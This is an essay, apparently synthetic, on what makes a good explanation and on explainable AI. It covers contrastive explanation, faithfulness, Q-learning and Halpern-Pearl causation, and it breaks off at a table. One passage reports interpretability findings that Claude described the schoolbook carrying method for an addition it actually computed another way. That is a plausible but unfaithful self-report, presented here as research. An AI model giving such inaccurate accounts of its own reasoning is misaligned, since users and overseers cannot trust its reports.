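# What makes an explanation good, and how far explanations of AI systems meet the standard: contrast, cause, selection and conversation

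## What an explanation is, and how a learning agent comes to act

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system did what it did. It is needed because engineers now build systems, such as neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data. No programmer wrote the rule by which a neural network turns down a loan or steers a robot, and people cannot read the numbers inside it as reasons. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, promises people "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that neither law defines what an explanation is.

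One definition from philosophy is that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts this definition in a review of research on how people explain things to one another. Suppose a delivery robot took a long corridor when it could have taken a short, crowded one or waited for the crowd to clear. Someone who asks "Why did the robot take the long corridor?" already accepts that it did. Philosophers call this accepted fact, which needs explaining, the explanandum. The explanans is the part that explains it, which comes after "because".

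But "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. A technician could use sensor readings and arithmetic to explain how the robot came to take its detour, but the person waiting for the parcel more likely wants to know what the detour was for. Both are requests for what Miller calls an everyday explanation, an account of why one particular thing happened rather than of the general relationships that science looks for.

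The word "explanation" also refers to two processes and a product. Suppose an engineer works out from the robot's records everything that contributed to the detour: the crowd, the parcel's destination, and the way the robot's training penalised collisions. She then picks out the crowd as the cause worth mentioning. Miller calls this the cognitive process, and psychologists call its first half, finding the causes, attribution. Her sentence, "the short corridor was crowded", is the product. Telling it to the person waiting is the social process, which succeeds only if that person ends up understanding. Miller complains that much AI research stops at attribution. A program that displays a chain of causes on a screen leaves a lay user to construct an explanation from it. The psychologist Denis Hilton made the same point from grammar, noting that "explain" is a three-place verb because someone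 explains something to someone.

### Justification, interpretability and scope

A justification gives reasons for accepting a decision, whereas an explanation reports how the decision came about. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan. A bank explains a refusal when it tells the applicant that her income is too low to cover the instalments safely. She may then ask who set the income threshold and why. If the bank answers that its credit policy protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford, it is justifying the refusal, and she could find its reasons fair even if she dislikes the result. A justification can also hide the true reasons. In another of their examples, a company's software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and the company says that it hires nearby to support the local economy. Its real motive may be to keep poorer applicants out.

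In the definition Miller uses, interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining the decision is one way to achieve this. Another is to build a system simple enough to read directly, such as a credit score that adds up three weighted items. Like many AI researchers, Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that an applicant's two recent defaults and low income pushed her risk score above the cutoff. A global explanation covers the whole system, for example that defaults weigh most across all applicants, followed by income and then employment. For systems that act over time, an explanation can also cover a sequence of actions. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than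 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the agent's entire way of behaving. An explanation at one level does not replace one at another, since someone can learn that the robot avoided a crowd this morning without knowing how it treats crowds in general.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard terms for this difference. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. For example, a judge might rely on a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend because the program gives a convincing but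 inaccurate explanation for it.

They also show why user satisfaction, and even user success, cannot establish that an explanation is true. A tool that is supposed to highlight the words that swayed a language model could instead highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show which words swayed the model.

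Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59. Two computations ran side by side, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Similarly, in a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

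In both cases, evidence independent of the explanation exposed the error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), which discusses the face experiment, states the requirement in causal terms: an explanation is faithful when the internal state plays the role in producing the output that the explanation gives it. Researchers can test this by changing the internal state. Anthropic's researchers thought that when Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represents Texas and uses that to reach Austin. They replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. If it had stayed Austin, that would have been evidence against their explanation.

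Such checks take a lot of work, and perfect faithfulness is probably impossible because any explanation loses something by simplifying. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Measuring that degree is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

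Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness should count. Miller accepts that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that designing for persuasiveness is an ethical problem, because a person who asks an AI system for an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be talked into the decision. The second position seems stronger for anyone who has to decide when to rely on a system, since a convincing but false explanation doesn't help them predict where the system will fail.

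### Miller's review and its four findings

Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, first circulated his review in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2019. He surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and presented those he judged most current and relevant. The review is one scholar's reading of a large literature and does not pool results statistically.

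Miller draws four main findings from it. Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are selected, because people expect to hear only one or two causes from a possibly endless list, and certain biases guide the choice. They are social, because one person passes knowledge to another in a kind of conversation, guided by a sense of what the other already believes. The fourth finding, under the heading "probabilities probably don't matter", is that good explanations are causal. Miller grants that truth and likelihood are important, but claims that citing a probability or a statistical pattern explains less well than citing a cause.

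Contrast, selection and conversation mostly concern how well an explanation suits a person. The demand for causes requires the explanation to reflect how the system works. Without that demand, a false answer could still be brief, relevant and well suited to its listener.

Miller wrote the review because he thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. In a companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from Alan Cooper, who had blamed badly designed software on programmers designing for themselves. They argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who does not. As evidence, they examined 17 papers on the topic from the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Four cited relevant social science, and only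 one built its method on it. Fourteen presented something that could be tested, and four of those used data from human behaviour to evaluate it. Miller and colleagues called this a light scan, and it is too small to prove much.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, later asked the same question of 18,254 papers. A keyword search found 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned human evaluation, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed user studies in papers whose titles and abstracts used none of the expected phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. Even by that figure, most researchers who propose a way of explaining AI do not test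 whether it explains anything to people.

Findings about how people explain things to each other may not carry over to machines. To argue that they do, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. A 1944 experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel supports the first part of this argument. They showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. The experiment doesn't show whether such a description would be true of a machine, which depends on how the machine comes to act.

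### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. For the delivery robot, the state might include its position, the parcel's destination and the number of people in each corridor. Its actions are to take the long corridor, take the short one, or wait. The designer might write a reward function that adds points for a delivery and subtracts them for time spent and for bumping into people.

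A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which can mean passing up reward now. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which is how much reward the agent can expect to accumulate from a state onwards. For example, the robot loses no reward when it first turns into the short corridor, but it runs into trouble a few metres later.

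To compare actions, many agents use Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. "Expects" is meant mathematically here, as an average over what might happen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a definition that, written out term by term, comes to this:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s, first action a]

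The r's are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The first action need not be the one the policy would choose, so the short corridor has a Q-value even on a morning when the robot never enters it.

The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. In the method called Q-learning, which Saulières sets out, it corrects its estimate after every step:

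Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in that state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate. If the robot pushes into a crowd and hits someone, the estimate for entering crowded corridors drops a little, and over many trips such corrections add up to a preference. When there are too many states to list, a neural network approximates the Q-values.

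After training, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value, so "the long corridor had the highest Q-value" is a true answer to why it went that way. It is also nearly useless to the person waiting for the parcel, because the Q-value combines delivery, time and collisions into a single number. A reward-based explanation would show that the robot could expect to lose more points on time in the long corridor than in the short one, but fewer on collisions, and that the saving on collisions outweighed the extra loss on time. Reward decomposition, the technique behind such comparisons, has the agent learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward.

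## Contrast: why this rather than that

Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long corridor probably expected it to take the short one. Miller, who counts contrast among his four findings, takes two terms for such questions from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A contrastive question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. In conversation people often say only "Why P?" and leave the listener to infer the foil. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that the relevant alternatives depend on the context, including the questioner's interests.

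### Fact, foil and difference

Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it". Suppose Elizabeth was hot, the window was stuck and Michael was carrying a tray. All three are true answers about the same event, but each suits a different questioner. "She was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected the door to stay closed. Someone who expected her to open the window needs to hear that it was stuck, because heat was a reason to open either one. Someone who expected Michael to open the door needs to hear about the tray.

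The foil may even affect whether an explanation is true. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example "Adam ate the apple because he was hungry". This can sound true when the foil is that he gave the apple back to Eve, but false when the foil is that he ate a pear, since a pear would also have satisfied his hunger.

Miller credits the first clear definition of contrastive explanation to Germund Hesslow, a philosopher and neuroscientist. Hesslow defined what needs explaining as the difference between an object *a*, which has a property *E*, and the members of a reference class *R*, which lack it. If *a* is a spider, *R* is beetles and *E* is having eight legs, the question is why the spider has eight legs when beetles do not. Hesslow thought that the choice of comparison determines which causes are relevant, and that the best explanation is the one that brings out the most differences.

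Lipton independently reached a similar view, which he called the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and show that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to Q's not happening. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton applies this condition to the philosopher David Lewis's 1979 trip to Monash University in Australia. Monash's invitation explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if Oxford did not invite him. If both universities had invited him, Monash's invitation would still have been a cause of his going there, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

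A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual, because neither happened. A counterfactual changes the supposed cause. To test whether heat caused Elizabeth to open the door, we imagine that she was not hot and ask whether she would still have opened it. A foil changes the outcome, so that the door stays closed or Michael opens it. Miller notes that some authors use "counterfactual" for both. According to Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, AI researchers often conflate the two as well. In AI research, a "counterfactual explanation" usually describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. This is hard to tell apart from a contrastive explanation when a program can only approve or refuse a loan, since there is only one other output to ask about,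 but the difference is clear when there are three or more possible outputs.

### From surprise to difference

The argument that explanations are contrastive is that people ask why an event happened when it surprises them, which means they expected something else. The event is the fact, and the expected alternative is the foil. A good answer therefore only has to cite what differs between the two.

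In research that Miller reviews, people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, which supports the claim about surprise, but only as a tendency. A teacher also asks students to explain things she already understands, and some people are just curious. The psychologist Bertram Malle adds that people ask for explanations partly to manage their dealings with others, for example to influence what someone does.

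It is less clear that a surprised person had expected a particular alternative. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners work out the foil when a why-question leaves it unstated. Their 200 participants read 15 short scenes. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and it is hotter outside than in. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. One group judged whether the questioner meant "instead of Frank", "instead of not opening it" or "instead of turning on the air conditioning". A second group, which did not know what Sally had done, picked the alternative that could happen next. The other two groups knew. One picked the alternative closest to what she had done, and the other picked what could have happened instead.

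Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the foil, accounting for 67% of the variation in how often participants chose each one, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for expectations formed in advance. Besch and Gerstenberg think this is because learning the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. Once Sally has opened the window, a listener can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour, and using the air conditioning becomes the obvious alternative. A foil can therefore be something that nobody predicted. Because the questioners were fictional, the experiment measured what listeners take a question to mean, and people who are really surprised may have a different foil in mind. Still, it is safer to treat the foil as whatever would have seemed more natural in hindsight.

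The claim that an answer need only cite a difference is attractive because it keeps answers short. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by features such as legs, eyes and wings. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would list every feature that mattered. An explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" need only say that the animal has six legs. If the foil is "fly", the legs are irrelevant because flies also have six. The answer is then that the animal has two eyes, while a fly has five in Miller's simplified scheme.

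Lipton calls this benefit "sufficiency on the cheap". Listing conditions that together guaranteed a real event is nearly impossible. But someone giving a contrastive answer can take for granted everything the fact and the foil share, and only has to say what made the fact happen rather than the foil.

Lipton also admits that his account leaves several things unsettled, including what counts as a "corresponding" event. Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that does not help to explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* illustrates the general difficulty with a carton of milk that went off because Clover failed to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would cite her failure to do so as the explanation. People usually know which absence matters, but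 Lipton wanted a principle for identifying it and did not offer one.

Some contrasts are also difficult because they involve only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up. There is no second thermometer whose temperature stayed the same, so it makes little sense to look for an event that was missing there. Lipton suggests that such cases need a counterfactual element, an account of what would have been different earlier if the mercury had fallen.

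He also leaves open what to say when there are several differences, especially when some favor the outcome and others count against it. This matters for any machine that weighs advantages against disadvantages. The long corridor spares the delivery robot some collisions but takes more time. Both are differences between the fact and the foil, but the extra time counts against the robot's choice. The Difference Condition does not settle whether a good answer should mention the extra time as well as the avoided collisions.

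### Questions without a foil

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. In their classification, which Miller sets out, a plain-fact question is simply "Why does this object have this property?" Contrastive questions compare the object's property with another property it might have had, compare the object with a different object, or compare the object with itself at another time. A loan applicant could ask any of them:

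| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the bank refuse my application? |
| Contrast between properties | Why did the bank refuse my application rather than approve it? |
| Contrast between objects | Why did the bank refuse my application when it approved my neighbour's? |
| Contrast between times | Why did the bank refuse me this year when it approved me last year? |

Van Bouwel and Weber think people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens and plain-fact questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Answering a plain-fact question requires tracing an unbroken chain of causes over time. Their later paper, *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (2009), discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's related distinction between explanations that give a fact's causes and explanations that fit it into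 a unified view of the world. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, also separates plain from contrastive why-questions. He holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which one can do without mentioning a foil.

Defenders of contrast can reply that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than not-P?" This saves the claim but leaves it nearly empty. Any cause without which P would not have happened makes a difference between P and not-P, so the foil rules out none of them. Miller reports Lipton's view that explaining a fact without a contrast requires citing all its causes. Lipton adds that "Why P rather than not-P?" is hardly a definite question. If a runner called Johnson won a race, he might have lost it in countless ways, and what would have had to be different beforehand depends on which way we imagine. "Why did Johnson win rather than Christie?" is much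 easier to answer.

So the claim that all explanation is contrastive is either doubtful or nearly empty. Still, people often have a particular alternative in mind and need an answer that addresses it. This weaker claim is enough to justify testing AI explanations for contrast, although an engineer who wants the whole chain of events behind a crash is not asking for a contrastive explanation.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben accepted that people ask contrastive questions but denied that these need a theory of their own. In his view, to explain why P happened rather than Q is to explain why P happened and Q did not, which ordinary theories of explanation already cover.

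Lipton shows that the simplest such reduction fails, because explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q does not always explain why P happened rather than Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, and he and Williams run well in thin air but Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams, even though Johnson's victory ruled out a win for either of them.

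Explaining both P and not-Q avoids this mistake but can make the useful part of the answer hard to find. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete explanation, deducing the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the causes in this explanation also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. To repair the car, Lipton needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally, even though Ruben may be right that contrast adds nothing to the theory of what a cause is.

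### Foils that are compatible with the fact

The fact and the foil often exclude each other. The robot, for example, cannot take both corridors at once. But Lipton points out that many sensible foils are compatible with the fact. One can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, even though both men could have had it. Similarly, an Indian peasant comparing this year with other years in India may blame a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official comparing India with other countries may blame the Indian government for failing to store enough food.

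These cases do not fit the idea that the foil is whatever the questioner expected in place of the fact, since Jones was never going to fall ill in place of Smith. They are also a problem for Lewis's account, which explains a contrast by citing a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. This requirement is too weak. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, so on Lewis's account it explains the contrast even if Jones also had syphilis. Lipton's account gives the right result, because on it Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have the disease.

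The question still sounds as if only one of the two men could have fallen ill. According to Lipton, this is because Jones stands in for a healthy Smith. The questioner really wants to know how Smith's past would have differed if Smith had stayed healthy, but that question is too vague to answer on its own. Comparing Smith with Jones makes it precise by holding fixed everything their histories have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about.

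In a later paper that formally defines contrastive causes, Miller calls questions about two things that both happened "bi-factual". The loan applicant who asks about her neighbour is asking a bi-factual question. She wants to know how two real applications differed, so telling her what would have got hers approved does not answer her question.

### Contrast in learning and advice

An experiment by the psychologists Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller cites, supports the idea that people look for contrasts when they explain. Some participants described robots, while others explained why the robots belonged to a particular category. Both groups then did tasks that tested whether they could transfer what they had learned. The describers mentioned significantly more features overall, while the explainers concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. As Besch and Gerstenberg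 summarise it, the explainers were implicitly referring to an alternative category, and this affected how well they learned and transferred the concepts. Categorising things naturally draws attention to differences, though, so the result is weaker evidence about explanations of single events.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations make an AI system's advice more useful. They asked people recruited online to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 during which most people had an AI system's help, and finally five more alone to measure what they had learned. The analysis covered 628 people, randomly assigned to five conditions.

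One group had no AI help. A second received what Buçinca and colleagues call unilateral explanations, which list everything in favour of the AI's suggestion. Participants in this group read that pilates suited Natalie's fitness level, her goals and her liking for indoor group activities. A third group received contrastive explanations with a predicted foil. The researchers had trained a simple model on other laypeople's answers to predict the most likely wrong choice. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that although it may build muscle better, pilates does more for flexibility. The fourth group received the same kind of explanation with a randomly chosen foil. People in the fifth group made their own choice first, and the AI system then contrasted its suggestion with that choice.

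| Condition | Correct answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |

These scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The predicted foil led to higher scores than the unilateral explanation, 47% against 39%, a statistically significant but modest difference. It did not make the same people more accurate while they had the AI's help, when the figures were 56% against 58%, a difference that could easily be chance.

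The results for the other foils are harder to interpret. Using the person's own choice as the foil did not do significantly better than the unilateral explanation, although it should be ideal if contrast helps by addressing a person's own mistake. This is possibly because people whose choice already matched the AI's had no mistake to address and received a unilateral explanation instead. The random foil did worse than the predicted one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list was a fairly reasonable choice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this particular design taught people more, but weaker evidence that it did so because the foil matched what they were thinking.

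Contrast did not protect people from bad advice either. The researchers made the AI give wrong advice in about two cases out of seven. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, whether they read unilateral explanations or contrasts with a predicted foil. In these cases the foil was even worse than the exercise the AI recommended, so the comparison made a bad suggestion look good. An explanation can cite a real difference between two options and still lead someone away from a third option that is better than both.

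The final five questions also measured skill at choosing exercises, which is different from understanding how the AI system reached its suggestions. Someone could learn from the explanations that pilates improves flexibility and still not know when the system was likely to fail.

### Finding a foil that nobody stated

A system that explains itself contrastively needs a foil, and people often don't state one. Besch and Gerstenberg use a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show how a true answer can fail to answer the question asked. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

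According to Buçinca and colleagues, many existing methods take the foil from the model itself, typically the output it came closest to giving. This output is easy to compute, but it may never have occurred to the user. Predicting the foil from data on human choices, as Buçinca and colleagues did, seems more promising. But their model predicted what an average person would choose, and the people whose answers it was trained on disagreed a good deal. The researchers suggest building a separate model for each user or, in medicine, making the foil the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend.

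Language models might infer the foil from the question and its context, as people do. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their 15 scenes to four language models and checked how often each model's most common choice matched people's. Llama-3.1-70B matched in 12 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched in six and five, and guessing would match in about five. More capable models have since been released and may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the foil.

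Asking for it has a drawback. In the exercise experiment, people who had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast straight away. But the system had made them commit to an answer and then criticised it. Letting someone with a question add the alternative they had in mind asks less of them and might not have the same effect.

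### The contrastive test

An explanation passes the contrastive test if it changes with the foil and cites a difference between the fact and the foil. Applying the test means asking about the same decision with at least two foils and comparing the answers. For example, "the long corridor had the highest Q-value" fails because the robot would give that answer whether it was asked why it didn't take the short corridor or why it didn't wait for the crowd to clear. The robot could pass by citing fewer collisions when the foil is the short corridor and a faster delivery when the foil is waiting. Naming the parcel's destination to explain why it didn't take the short corridor would also fail, since both corridors lead there.

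An explanation can pass this test even if the difference it cites had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the long corridor has a blue carpet and the short one a grey carpet. A robot would pass if it cited the carpet when asked about the short corridor and the time saved when asked about waiting. Lipton's condition is stricter because it requires a causal difference. To find out whether the carpet meets it, someone would have to change the carpet and see which way the robot goes.

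## Cause: what would have changed the outcome

Whether a difference meets Lipton's condition depends on what counts as a cause. Philosophers don't agree on this, but the accounts most useful for testing AI explanations compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Why a statistic leaves the question open

Suppose someone takes a ball out of a bag and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" is true and makes the colour certain, but it doesn't explain how this ball came to be red, whereas "Somebody painted it" does. Miller takes this example from John and Susan Josephson, who point out that the same statistic is a good answer if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag. The contents of the bag helped to cause that, since a bag with some blue balls in it might have produced a blue one.

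Miller adds the example of a student who asks her teacher why she got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students scored about 50% will not satisfy her. Hearing why most of them did, for example because the exam was too long, would help, and hearing where she herself lost marks would help more.

The claim that statistics explain poorly rests mainly on these examples, which are persuasive but appeal to the reader's intuition rather than to experiments. Miller does cite studies by the psychologist John McClure, in which people judged explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by their probability. But probability there means how likely an explanation is to be true, not whether it cites a statistic. A bank that tells an applicant "we refuse most people with your income" is giving her the same kind of statistic as the class average.

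A statistic can still be a cause. In a conversation Miller imagines, a user asks the arthropod program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set had the label "spider". This is a good answer because the training process used those labels to form the program's rule.

### Counterfactuals and interventions

According to an old theory, usually credited to David Hume, one type of event causes another if the second always follows the first. But two things can go together because a third causes both. A spider's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs, so the legs are a reliable sign that it is a spider but don't cause it to be one.

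In David Lewis's counterfactual account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In an experiment that Miller cites, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between two balls. People looked along the path that a ball would have taken without the collision.

The interventionist account, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, is more specific about how to imagine the cause away. C is a cause of E if someone could change E by intervening on C, which means setting C directly without changing anything else that might affect E by another route. If an engineer changes the arthropod program's leg-count input from eight to six, the program no longer outputs "spider", whereas removing two legs from a real spider does not turn it into an insect. The leg count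 is therefore a cause of the program's decision but not of the animal's being a spider, as Miller notes in *Contrastive Explanation*.

It is much easier to intervene in software than in history. Nobody can rerun 1979 without Monash's invitation to Lewis, but an engineer can restart a program with one value changed and everything else the same. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

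### When it would have happened anyway

The but-for test can give the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a definition of "actual cause", meaning the cause of one particular event, that can handle such cases. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and with equations that fix the value of each variable from the others. The bottle needs five variables, each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). The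 equations are:

SH = ST  
BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0  
BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

The second equation captures the fact that Billy's rock can only hit the bottle if Suzy's has not already done so. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. A set of values X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

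1. Both X = x and the outcome actually happened.
2. There is some other value x′ and some set of other variables W such that, if we set X to x′ and hold W at the values it actually had, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw meets the first condition because she threw and the bottle broke. It meets the third because it is a single event with nothing to leave out. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

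The second condition does most of the work. In the actual situation, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. We may hold that fact fixed while we imagine Suzy not throwing:

| What we change | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" | No | No | Stays whole |
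| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Shatters |

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of the third row. Billy's throw does not count as one, because the bottle would still shatter without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down, and neither takes effect before the other. On the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Similarly, suppose a bank's program refuses anyone with a low income and anyone with a recent default, and an applicant has both. If the bank mentions only her income, she may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of the default.

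Halpern and Pearl's original version, from 2001, allowed W to take values it never had, which led to some strange results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition counted A loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version avoids this by holding other variables only at their actual values. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions the most influential accounts of causation available, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

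Halpern accepts that he cannot prove that any definition is right, and he describes a case where all three versions conflict with most people's intuitions. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though it only counteracted a danger it had created.

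Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, the flip does not count as a cause of the arrival. If it has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track", we can hold the first at "no" and imagine the switch unflipped. The train then has no track and does not arrive, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern avoids this result by ruling out such abnormal situations.

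Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on a model as a merit, since it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the world. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock likewise argue in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that a suitable choice of variables can accommodate people's differing judgments. Two honest engineers could therefore describe the same AI program with different variables and name different causes.

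### Contrastive causes

Halpern's definition does not mention a foil. Miller adds one in *Contrastive Explanation*, where he turns Lipton's Difference Condition into a formal definition. A contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The first half gives the values that some variables actually had, and the second gives the values that would have helped to produce the foil. The pair must meet five conditions:

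1. The actual values x are at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some situation that the model allows, the values y would be at least part of an actual cause of the foil.
4. The two halves have no value in common.
5. The pair is as large as it can be while meeting the other four conditions.

Suppose the arthropod program labels a picture "bee" and someone asks why it did not say "fly". Its simplified table of features includes these two rows:

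| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

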